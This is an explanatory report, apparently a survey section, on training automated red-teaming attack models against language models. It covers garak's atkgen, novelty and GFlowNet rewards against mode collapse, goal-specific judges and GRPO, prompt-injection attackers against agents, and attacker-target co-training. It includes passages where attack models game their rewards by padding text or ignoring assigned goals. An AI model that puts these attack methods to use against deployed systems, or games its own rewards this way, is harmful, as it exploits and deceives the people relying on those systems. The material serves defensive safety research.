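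The hit log entries may also need converting, because atkgen learns from pairs of a target's reply and the message that follows. Many other probes send a single prompt, which could only become an opening message with an empty input. Recent hit logs store the prompt as a record of the conversation, so a user could split longer conversations into pairs.

For people repairing a model, DefectDojo combines all the logged hits that share a probe, target and detector into a single finding, because the wording changes from scan to scan while the weakness stays the same. Someone retraining the attack model needs the separate log entries, because it should learn the variety of wording.

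### Retraining and the default attack model in 2026

Derczynski and colleagues write that garak's attack generation "also learns from scans", but the documentation describes no feature that does this automatically. In June 2026, the settings it listed for atkgen included the length and number of conversations, the choice of attack model and the handling of that model's output. None of them started training or referred to a hit log. The documentation's page on reports describes the hit log as a standard output of a scan and does not mention training either. Retraining therefore seems to be up to users, who would have to prepare the data, fine-tune a model and enter its name in the settings.

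By default, atkgen still uses a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for toxicity. sunnyware's *attackgeneration* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the model as last updated in April 2025. garak's documentation for the development version still listed the same default in May 2026.

The project's own description of atkgen has not changed much either. In December 2024, the project's introductory page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, called atkgen a prototype that was mostly stateless (a stateless tool keeps no memory of the conversation), used GPT-2 "for now" and supported only toxicity. NVIDIA used the same words for version 0.15.0 in 2026. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, a short assessment of the scanner, lists two later releases, in August and September 2026, which may have changed some of this.

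Even so, people probably still run the prototype. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, a guide to its auditing service, includes atkgen in an example list of probes. garak also has a newer probe, off by default, that keeps the whole conversation in memory. According to garak's documentation, the newer probe's attack model follows written instructions and needs no fine-tuning on past hits.

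### Limits that the authors name

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that atkgen is basic. It uses a version of GPT-2 with about 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of DeepMind's attack model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before developers commonly trained language models to follow instructions. The researchers chose to target toxicity, an obvious failure that developers already train their models to avoid, and did not know how good their classifier was. They are most critical of the missing memory, which they consider barely acceptable even for a first version.

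They accepted these limits because they wanted a test that anyone could run. A model as small as GPT-2 works on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and atkgen uses it that way by default. They also published the scanner openly, arguing that finding and reporting weaknesses makes systems safer overall.

The garak paper also offers atkgen as a template for other failures. A user would replace the toxicity classifier with another detector, use it to select conversations, and fine-tune a new attack model on pairs from those conversations. In principle, this takes little work, because nothing else in the procedure depends on toxicity.

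However, the new detector has to find some failures in the recorded conversations. The kettle shop's Birchway detector would find nothing in Anthropic's collection, because the people in those conversations had no reason to discuss the shop's rival. The shop would need records of its own assistant, including enough conversations in which the assistant recommended Birchway. A new assistant has no records, and a good assistant's records contain few failures. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own questions and sending them to the target, which also made their method more expensive.

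## Why trained attackers repeat themselves, and what was tried against it (2022 to 2026)

Trained attack models tend to repeat one successful kind of prompt, a problem called mode collapse. DeepMind's did this in 2022 with questions about invisibility. Mode collapse results from the training objective, so later researchers mostly changed what they rewarded. Their attack models produced more varied prompts, at least by the measures they chose. In November 2026, a study of AI agents suggested that some of this variety was only in the wording.

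### Why one prompt wins

Suppose the kettle shop's attack model can write only three prompts. The target model recommends Birchway 60% of the time when asked whether a sister is right to prefer it, 50% of the time when asked for a fair comparison of all brands, and 10% of the time when asked for a poem about kettles. If the attack model writes these prompts with probabilities a, b and c, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.1c.

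Writing all three equally often gives an expected reward of 0.40. Dropping the poem and splitting the probability evenly between the other two gives 0.55. Asking only about the sister gives 0.60, the highest possible value. Knowing about the comparison question would also be useful to the shop, since it exposes a weakness and works half of the time, but any probability given to it lowers the expected reward.

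Training gets there gradually. The average reward starts at 0.40 and the comparison question earns 0.50, so training at first makes that question more likely. Once the attack model asks about the sister more than four times as often as it asks for a poem, the average rises above 0.50, and training makes the comparison question less likely.

The attack model also learns only about prompts that it writes. If it finds the comparison question early and never mentions a sister, it can settle on the weaker prompt. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, blame the lack of variety on both problems: training reinforces the prompts that already work, and nothing in the objective rewards finding new ones. More randomness doesn't solve the second problem, because the attack model may just alternate between a few familiar prompts.

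### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues added a reward for prompts that differ from everything the attack model has written since training began. For a prompt x and a reply y, the attack model tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(p_r(x)/p_0(x)) − λ log p_r(x) + w₁B₁(x) + w₂B₂(x).

The first two terms are the detector's score and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in 2022. The third, an entropy bonus, rewards prompts that the attack model rarely writes. B₁ and B₂ are the novelty rewards, and λ, w₁ and w₂ set the weight of each added term.

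B₁ is the negative of the Self-BLEU score against all earlier prompts, so it penalises repeated wording. B₂ penalises repeated meaning, using the cosine similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

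In the kettle shop example, repetition might eventually lower the sister question's total from 0.6 to 0.4. A new comparison question with a total of 0.5 would then score higher. Repetition would lower that question's total too, and the attack model would have to find another question.

The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model this way. When the target was another GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, from clearly more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also drew more toxic replies. Changing the drift penalty or sampling prompts more randomly did not match this combination of success and variety. Rewarding the attack model for varied replies did not match it either, because the model could get them with prompts it had already used.

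Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 with extensive safety training. The examples they print look like false positives, since the replies are confused but few people would call them toxic. In one, the chatbot tells the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, the chatbot denies that college football is a real activity.

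A later test supports this reading. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, ran the novelty method against the same Llama 2 model with a different classifier. The method found no prompt whose reply the classifier scored above 0.2.

Because novelty rewards are added to the detector's score, a prompt can receive them even if the attack fails. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights on these rewards need tuning so that novelty does not dominate. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the history of prompts encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

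### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the aim of training so that the attack model would write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, giving every prompt that works some chance of being written. They used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method originally developed for finding many good candidates in problems such as designing biological sequences.

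The table applies different rules to the kettle shop's three prompts. The rule in the last row starts by raising each success rate to the tenth power, which exaggerates the differences between them.

| Rule | Sister | Comparison | Poem | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| Maximise reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Proportional to reward | 50.0% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
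| Proportional to reward to the tenth power | 86.1% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 58.6% |

Sampling prompts in proportion to reward gives a success rate about eight percentage points lower than maximising reward, but the attack model still produces the comparison question. This result depends on how sharply the reward distinguishes between prompts. When it does so too sharply, as in the last row, the attack model is close to collapse again.

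Lee and colleagues used the reward R(x) = exp(m(x)/β) · p_0(x)^(1/γ), where m(x) is the average of log r(x, y) over several replies. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts, meaning those the starting model is likely to write. The numbers β and γ control how sharply each factor distinguishes between prompts.

During training, the method reduces the squared error (log Z + log p_r(x) − log R(x))² for each prompt, where Z is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The error is zero when p_r(x) equals R(x)/Z, the prompt's share of the total reward. With the toy example's plain success rates as rewards, Z would be 1.2. If the attack model asked about the sister 90% of the time, training would lower that probability towards 50%, even though no other prompt succeeds as often.

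The ideal result is not entirely new. When γ is 1, R(x) has the same form as the distribution that Korbak and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to a known kind of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. The practical difference is in the training, which can reuse stored prompts and samples some new ones more randomly than the attack model normally would.

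Even so, the GFlowNet had trouble with targets that rarely fail. Only 11.6% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept the prompts from the first stage that scored well on both toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned the original language model on them, weighting each prompt equally. Garak's attack generator also relies on this kind of rejection sampling, but its hit log is less varied. The second stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first, and raised the success rate to 85.2%.

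Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a 98.5% success rate on the same target by writing almost the same prompt every time. On ten other models, its prompts succeeded 90.8% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The two-stage attack model succeeded between 22.9% and 77.2% of the time on those ten. The novelty method found nothing that worked on Gemma-2b-it or any of the other models. A repeated prompt may depend on a quirk of one target, so training against many targets at once can also encourage variety.

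Lee and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each method's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage model's prompts resisted attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, but the copies trained on those methods' prompts still failed against the two-stage model. The classifier that provided the reward also judged this test, so any mistakes it makes also affect the comparison.

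GFlowNets can collapse as well. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe them as notorious for unstable training and say that noisy rewards make the collapse worse. Their version avoids estimating Z by comparing prompts in pairs. In the kettle shop, the sister question should be 1.2 times as likely as the comparison question, whatever the value of Z. They also exclude unreliable rewards from training. An attack model must also find a prompt before it can sample it in proportion to its reward, and *DiveR-CT* objects that such sampling does not push the model to search for new kinds of prompt.

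### Separating the goal from the attack

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that did not work. In the research behind that post, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues split the work into two steps (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A language model first produces a long list of goals. The attack model then receives one goal at a time, with an example of a simple attack, and learns to achieve that goal.

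For the kettle shop, the goals might be to make the assistant recommend a Birchway kettle, praise Birchway toasters or link to Birchway's website. This list of goals provides variety before training starts, and its entries don't have to work as attacks. But an attack model could still use the same trick for every goal, such as mentioning a sister.

Beutel and colleagues therefore let the attack model make several attempts at each goal and showed it the earlier ones. From the second attempt on, part of the reward was 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Attempts at the same goal always share some content, so the researchers identified the directions in the embeddings that represented the goals and subtracted them before comparing attempts. The remainder would mostly reflect the style or tactics of the attack.

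They multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a new prompt that failed completely earned nothing, however different it was. One factor penalised length, because the attack model could easily appear more varied by adding arbitrary text.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, making ten attempts at each goal. The table gives their results for prompts meant to draw unsafe replies. Diversity is based on the cosine similarity between attacks, and higher numbers mean more varied attacks.

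| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

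Using separate goals and repeated attempts made the attacks much more varied but somewhat less successful. Results differed considerably between training runs, especially with the novelty reward, where the success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points over three runs.

The attack models also often ignored their goals. Half of the success reward came from a general moderation classifier and half from a judge that checked whether the specific goal was met, and the attack models mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. By the judge's criteria, the single-attempt version achieved its goal 15% of the time and the other two only 3%. In a separate test with prompt injections, where success depended only on the judge, the trained attack models achieved 32% to 42% of their goals, and their attacks were almost as varied as the untrained model's.

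### Training a selector of ingredients

At the bank Capital One, Zymet, Luo and colleagues trained a network much smaller than the attack model to choose the attack model's instructions, and left the attack model itself unchanged (*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, 2026). They started from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for disguising them. An earlier system, WildTeaming, had combined such requests and tactics at random.

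In each round, the selector scores several hundred random combinations of a request and a tactic. It predicts the reward of each one and how uncertain that prediction is, then draws a random score from the predicted range. The highest score usually goes to a combination with a high predicted reward, but sometimes to one whose reward is uncertain. The attack model writes a prompt from the highest-scoring combination, a judge checks the target's reply, and the verdict is used to train the selector. Combinations that have already succeeded are blocked, so the selector can't collect reward by repeating them.

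The selector has only about 2,200 parameters. It takes embeddings as input, so a success with one tactic also raises the scores of similar tactics. This lets it learn from a few thousand verdicts.

Zymet and colleagues compared a cautious setting, which explores more, with an aggressive one, which favours what has already worked. Against Llama-3-70B, 10,000 random combinations produced 876 hits, while the cautious setting produced 1,552 and the aggressive one 4,500. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random combination, which is true only of the aggressive setting.

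The number of different requests behind these hits rose much less, from 864 with random combination to 1,321 with the cautious setting and 1,052 with the aggressive one. Successful requests produced more than four hits each on average in the aggressive setting, compared with just over one in the cautious setting. The average similarity between successful attacks was about 0.26 for both random combination and the cautious setting, but 0.35 for the aggressive one. The aggressive setting was therefore more varied than random combination when measured by distinct requests, but less varied when measured by average similarity.

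The fixed attack model cannot collapse through training, and a team can say which known requests and tactics it has covered. But the selector can only recombine what people have already collected. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that systems that develop tactics from scratch may find new ones.

### Different wording, same weakness

Researchers need a measure of diversity both to reward it and to report it, but Beutel and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure. In their results, the novelty reward produced clearly more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, yet they found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye".

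In the kettle shop, for example, one customer asks whether her sister is right to prefer Birchway. Another says a plumber told him to buy the brand with the green logo, and asks whether that was good advice. These questions could score as fairly different on both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity because they mention different people. But the assistant makes the same mistake in both cases by deferring to someone else's opinion, so training it to handle one would probably help with the other.

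Prompts with nearly the same wording can also expose different weaknesses. "Compare your kettles with Birchway's in English" and "Compare your kettles with Birchway's in Welsh" differ by one word, so a measure of wording would treat them as near-duplicates. But if only the Welsh version works, the assistant's instruction may fail in other languages, which is a separate weakness that needs its own repair.

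A more direct test of whether two prompts exploit the same weakness is to repair the target against one and check whether the other still works. Doing this for every pair would be impractical, but Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to whole collections of prompts in their adversarial training experiment.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, looked for a measure that ignores wording and needs fewer resources. They studied prompt injections hidden in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduces thousands of these descriptions to a small dictionary of recurring strategies. For each new injection, another language model rates how completely the dictionary explains it. A rewording of a known strategy should score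 near 1, and a new kind of strategy near 0.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

He and colleagues used this measure to investigate a surprising result. They ran two existing attack models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same agents on 560 practice tasks. They then trained copies of the agents on the successful injections from each attack model and tested the copies with three kinds of attack that were not in their training.

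Against an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and collected 4,282. After the agent was trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's larger collection, the strongest test attack hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with only 11 after the same training on RL-Hammer's collection.

The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked for each agent and training method. The last column is for the researchers' own attack model.

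| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. For the Llama agent, the two collections were also almost the same size, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections. The evidence that a larger collection can be worse therefore comes mainly from the first row. That row compares two trained agents, so it does not show that training made an agent easier to hijack.

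Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Hijacking rates across ordinary tasks would therefore probably be lower than these figures.

He and colleagues think repetition is the likely cause. Both attack models had some protection against it. PISmith rewards random word choice, but reduces this reward once its attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer's developers had tried rewarding differences in wording or meaning, and found that the attack model could earn these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

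The strategy measure supports this explanation. The researchers built dictionaries from each collection as it grew and tested how well the dictionaries explained one of the unseen attacks. If an attack model kept finding relevant new strategies, the score should have kept rising. For RL-Hammer, it levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell from early in training.

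Their own attack model earns an extra reward of 1 minus the dictionary's score, but only if the injection succeeds. They rebuild the dictionary regularly and keep its old entries. With a fixed dictionary, the attack model could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If they removed old entries, the attack model could return to those strategies and earn the reward again.

This attack model scored about 0.60 on the same test, and its injections produced the strongest defence in all four settings. Its collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so a large number of attacks is not harmful in itself. He et al. caution that variety may not explain the whole improvement, because the collections also differed in size and sampling.

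## Judges written for each goal, and training by comparison within a group (2024 to 2026)

The first attack models learned from a classifier that recognised one broad kind of failure, usually offensive language. Testing for any other kind required another classifier, and many failures have none. From 2024, researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that receives separate written criteria for each goal, so one attack model could practise causing many kinds of failure. They also began scoring several attacks on the same goal together and training on the differences between them.

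### A criterion for each goal

A prompt injection might make an assistant answer in another language or announce that the user has won a car. Beutel and colleagues point out that no single detector covers everything an attacker might want, so they asked a language model to write each goal together with its own test of success. For example, the harmless goal "persuade the user to do daily exercise" is paired with the criterion "urges daily exercise". The criterion becomes a question for the judge, "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".

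The criteria have to be narrow. Beutel and colleagues used a language model to turn an existing collection of harmful requests into goals. Their instructions called for criteria that check, for example, whether a reply explains embezzlement in detail, rather than whether it explains how to commit a crime. With the broader criterion, the attack model could get its reward by eliciting advice on some easier crime.

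### Training for goals described in plain language

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to build an attack model that works on any goal a tester can describe (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026). They argue that the usual safety classifiers were trained on few examples of newer failures, such as writing malicious software or leaking private data. An attack model trained on such a classifier's judgements may also learn to provoke only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other failures.

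The method starts with a one-sentence description of the goal. A large language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, uses this description to write specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply. A "yes" means that the failure occurred. Software combines one example and one disguise into an instruction for the attack model. The attack model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge checks the reply against the rubric.

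For the kettle shop, the goal would be to make the assistant recommend Birchway. One example might be a customer choosing a wedding present, and one disguise might be asking on behalf of a sister. The rubric could include "Does the reply advise the customer to buy a Birchway product?" and "Does the reply steer the customer towards a rival without naming it?" The second question would catch the remark about the green logo, which the shop's string match missed.

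Padmakumar and colleagues give the attack model a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 if its output is too badly formatted for the software to find an attack in it. One appendix gives 0.2 for a success in what seems to be the same training run, but the main text and another appendix give 1. They tried two judges, a small fixed model and the target itself. Letting the target judge its own replies generally worked better.

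The attack model was Qwen3-8B, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model with its safety training intact. It practised on 15 goals taken from garak, most of them kinds of abusive or sexual language. The researchers held back another six, mostly about code. In three of these, the target has to write a program that relies on nonexistent software packages.

### Results on practised and held-out goals

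The researchers tested the attack model against two targets, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12b. Its success rate rose from 33.89% before training to 85% afterwards on the practised goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the held-out goals. The untrained model received the same detailed instructions, including the suggested disguise, so the difference comes from the training.

The gain on held-out goals is much smaller, but it is better evidence that the attack model learned something general. The test on practised goals used the training rubrics with a larger judge, so some of the improvement could come from learning what satisfies those rubrics. The test on held-out goals measured success with garak's detectors, which were not used in training.

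The averages also include some goals on which neither model ever succeeded. For these goals, the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked. For example, one detector looked for a web image whose address contained private data, but the instructions did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. A team that adds a new goal should therefore read the generated instructions before trusting a result of zero.

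Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. Padmakumar and colleagues chose their best model by success on the practised goals, so they did not select this one. For some held-out goals, success also peaked before the end of training, while success on the practised goals was still rising. A tester who wants an attack model for new goals would do better to set a few goals aside and use them to decide when to stop training. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the gap between the two versions could be chance.

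Training did not make the attacks more varied. Measured by cosine similarity, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. Much of the variety came from the instructions, which gave the attack model a different example and disguise each time.

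The researchers also tried a reward for differing from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks. In one setting, this raised variety and success on held-out goals, but in another, training collapsed and the attack model rarely succeeded.

### Giving credit for partial success

A yes-or-no verdict treats a flat refusal and a nearly successful attack as the same failure. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used a graded reward instead. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gives the target's reply three whole-number scores from 0 to 10. The first, a, measures how well the reply fulfils the attacker's goal, c measures how harmful its content is, and d measures how detailed it is. The reward is

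a(c + d)/200.

The highest possible value is 10 × 20/200 = 1. Suppose the kettle shop's judge counts favouring a rival as the harm. A customer asks which kettle to buy. The assistant says that Birchway makes good ones and mentions one of its models, but adds that the shop's own kettle is also worth considering. The judge might score this reply a = 8, c = 6 and d = 4, which gives a reward of 8 × (6 + 4)/200 = 0.4.

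If the attack makes the assistant insult the customer at length, the reply is harmful and detailed, so c and d could both be 10. But the reply has nothing to do with Birchway, so a is 0 and the reward is 0 × 20/200 = 0. If the judge averaged the three scores instead, this reply would earn two thirds of the maximum, and the attack model might learn to provoke insults whatever its goal was. Multiplication also makes extra harm or detail count for more when the reply is closer to the goal. One more point for detail adds 0.04 to the reward when a is 8, but only 0.01 when a is 2.

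The formula is less strict about harm. A reply that fits the goal perfectly and is very detailed but completely harmless still earns 10 × (0 + 10)/200 = 0.5. Bullwinkel and colleagues intended to require either harm or detail, so the judge has to use the score for a to mark down a harmless reply.

They built three other rewards in a similar way. Each multiplies the most important score by the others, so the reward is zero if that score is zero.

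| Text that the judge scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| The attack model's prompt | faithfulness to the goal × (use of the assigned strategy + coherence)/200 |
| The attack model's reasoning, if it writes any | commitment to the task × (conciseness + faithfulness to the goal)/200 |
| The target's reply to an ordinary request | relevance × detail/100 |

The prompt reward gives the attack model direct feedback on its writing and discourages it from drifting to an easier goal. The reasoning reward addresses the risk that an attack model with safety training may detect that it is writing an attack and refuse to continue. The last reward trains the target to resist attacks without refusing every request.

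In longer conversations, the judge scores the target's reply after every turn, whereas garak's attack generator gives every message in a selected conversation the same credit. With a score for each turn, the opening question about cleaning in the kettle shop conversation would get a reward near zero, and the question about the sister would get a high one. But a customer who first persuades the assistant to compare all brands fairly would also get little reward for that message, even if it made the later recommendation possible. The prompt reward may compensate for some of this, because it also depends on how well the messages build on one another.

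Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attack model against GPT-4.1 and used a separate classifier to judge the final tests. With a single prompt for each goal, training raised the attack model's success rate from 23.3% to 79.1% on one set of harmful requests and from 33.0% to 79.5% on another. In conversations, the rate rose from about 60% to about 90% on both sets. The researchers also tested several models without safeguards, and none succeeded more than 55% of the time, which shows that a model can agree to write attacks without being good at it.

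### Comparing several attacks on one goal

Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The attack model writes several attacks for the same goal, and training compares each attack's reward with the rewards of the rest of the group. Goals differ in difficulty, so a reward of 0.4 may be excellent for one goal and poor for another. Comparing attacks within a group accounts for this without a separate model to predict how well each attack should do.

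The result of the comparison is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly training makes an attack more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group spread + 0.1).

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. The small constant prevents division by zero. The value of 0.1 is only for this example, because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not give the value they used.

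Suppose the kettle shop's attack model tries four questions, which earn rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3. The first reward is 0.6 above the mean and the others are 0.2 below it, so the average squared difference is (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.12. The spread is the square root of this, about 0.346, and adding the constant of 0.1 gives 0.446. The successful question has an advantage of 0.6/0.446, or about 1.34, and each of the others has −0.2/0.446, or about −0.45. Training makes the first question more likely and the other three less likely.

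If all four questions earn the same reward, whether 0.1 or 0.9, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attack model then learns nothing from the comparison, even though the shop has paid for four replies and four verdicts.

Groups like this are common when success is very rare or very frequent. Padmakumar and colleagues used groups of five. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, about 95% of groups of that size would contain no successes. At an 85% success rate, about 44% would contain only successes. The penalty for bad formatting can still create differences within a group, but these only train the attack model to format its output correctly.

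Bullwinkel and colleagues use several rewards, so their attack model can learn more from a group of failed attacks. Even if every attack earns the same attack reward, the prompt rewards may differ. The researchers calculate the advantages for each reward separately before combining them, because a reward that varied widely within a group would otherwise outweigh one that varied only slightly.

### What failures and near misses add

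Group-relative training uses failed attacks as well as hits, and graded rewards make it useful even when no attack succeeds. Suppose the best question earns 0.4, as in the earlier example, and the other three earn 0.1 each. If the shop counts only rewards of 0.5 or more as hits, the hit log stays empty, leaving nothing to fine-tune on. In group-relative training, the best question has an advantage of about 0.98 and the others have about −0.33, so the attack model can improve on the best question in the next round.

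Without the constant, the near miss would have an advantage of 1.73, the same as the full success in the first group. A question that earned 0.12 when the others earned 0.10 would also get 1.73, although the difference might only reflect an inconsistent judge. With the constant at 0.1, that question's advantage is about 0.14.

Comparing within groups also stops easy goals from dominating training. Suppose the judge's output is only yes or no. Asking for a link to Birchway's website works in three attempts out of four, while asking for a recommendation works in one out of four. The hit log would contain three examples for the link and one for the recommendation, so fine-tuning on it would give the easier goal three times as much influence. In group-relative training, the one successful request for a recommendation has an advantage of 1.41, and the three successful requests for a link have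 0.47 each, also 1.41 in total.

None of this prevents mode collapse, because the comparison favours the best attack in a group even if all of them use the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attack model came to start its prompts with nearly the same words and the same kind of fictional scene. When they added a reward for less predictable wording, the model switched to a different fictional scene and varied the details. A stronger version of the reward made the prompts incoherent.

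### The cost in queries and verdicts

Group-relative training needs fresh attacks, and each one requires a reply from the target and at least one verdict. Padmakumar and colleagues generated five attacks for each of 36,220 instructions, or about 181,000 attacks per pass. A pass took about 15 hours on 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, and their best model required three passes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use additional rewards, which require more scores from the judge. For each goal, they generate eight single-prompt attacks, which require eight replies from the target and 16 scores from the judge, one for each prompt and one for each reply. For conversations, they run four at a time with up to three turns each, so a single goal can require 12 replies. OpenAI's attack model in *GPT-Red* requires further replies and scores because it tests drafts on the target, with feedback from judges, before it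 submits an attack.

Finding hits for fine-tuning also takes many queries when the target rarely fails. But a team can reuse hits from scans it has already run, without querying the target again. A hit log is also far easier to check by hand than 181,000 verdicts.

Both teams' trained attack models are much better than the untrained ones, but neither team compared its method with fine-tuning on hits for the same number of queries, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning from failures. For a small team with a useful hit log, fine-tuning is the cheaper method to try first. Group-relative training makes more sense when hits are scarce but the judge still scores a near miss above a flat refusal.

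## Training the attacker and the target together (2023 to 2026)

Most of the attack models described so far trained against a target that never changed. If developers repair the target while the attack model is still training, attacks that used to work stop earning reward, and the attack model has to find new ones. In 2023, researchers at Meta trained an attack model and a target model in alternating turns. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attack model that had trained against a group of targets while they were learning to resist it.

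The kettle shop example shows why this can help. Asking about the sister worked 60% of the time and asking for a comparison worked 50% of the time, so an attack model that only maximised reward ended up asking about the sister. Suppose the shop trains the assistant on those successful attacks until the sister question works only 5% of the time. The comparison question now earns ten times as much reward on average, so training favours it, as long as the attack model still writes it occasionally. The shop can then fix that weakness too.

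The loop can also fail. An assistant that trains only on the latest attacks may become vulnerable to earlier ones again. If the assistant improves much faster than the attack model, almost every attack fails and the attack model has little to learn from.

### Taking turns

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter Meta model and about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts, 1,700 of them for training. They first trained one copy to turn an attack prompt into a similar one. In each round, this attack model rewrote the prompts that had drawn unsafe replies in the previous round, the target replied, and two scoring models rated each reply for safety and helpfulness. They then trained the attack model on the prompts whose replies scored low for safety, and the target on the replies that scored high for both safety and helpfulness.

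The target therefore learned mainly from attacks it had already resisted. If the kettle shop's assistant recommends Birchway when asked about the sister, this method keeps the question to train the attack model but has no good reply to train the assistant on. Ge and colleagues worked around this problem in some rounds. In the first round, they also collected replies that the target wrote after reading a safety warning. In the last round, they sampled several replies to each prompt.

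After four rounds, the rate of unsafe replies to attack prompts had fallen by up to 84.7% according to a scoring model, but by 53.7% according to human evaluators. The target may have partly learned to satisfy the scoring model.

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) changed the method so that the target learned from its failures as well. In each of three rounds, their attack model wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 starting points, and the target replied five times to each prompt. A classifier labelled each round's 125,000 replies. For the target, the researchers then paired a safe reply with an unsafe reply to the same prompt, and for the attack model, they paired a successful prompt with a failed one from the same starting point.

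They trained both models on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which minimises

−log σ(β(g − b)).

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the preferred text than it was before the round, and b is the same quantity for the rejected text. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between g and b. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. With the same data, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred texts brought no improvement after one round, while training on pairs cut the target's failure rate on a fixed test set from 62.2% to 21.4%.

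The method needs at least one good reply to each attack. If the sister question works 60% of the time, five replies have about a 91% chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance falls to 23% for a question that works 95% of the time, so the target's worst weaknesses produce the fewest pairs.

Diao and colleagues also tested every version of the attack model against every version of the target. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled harmful.

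| Attack model | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
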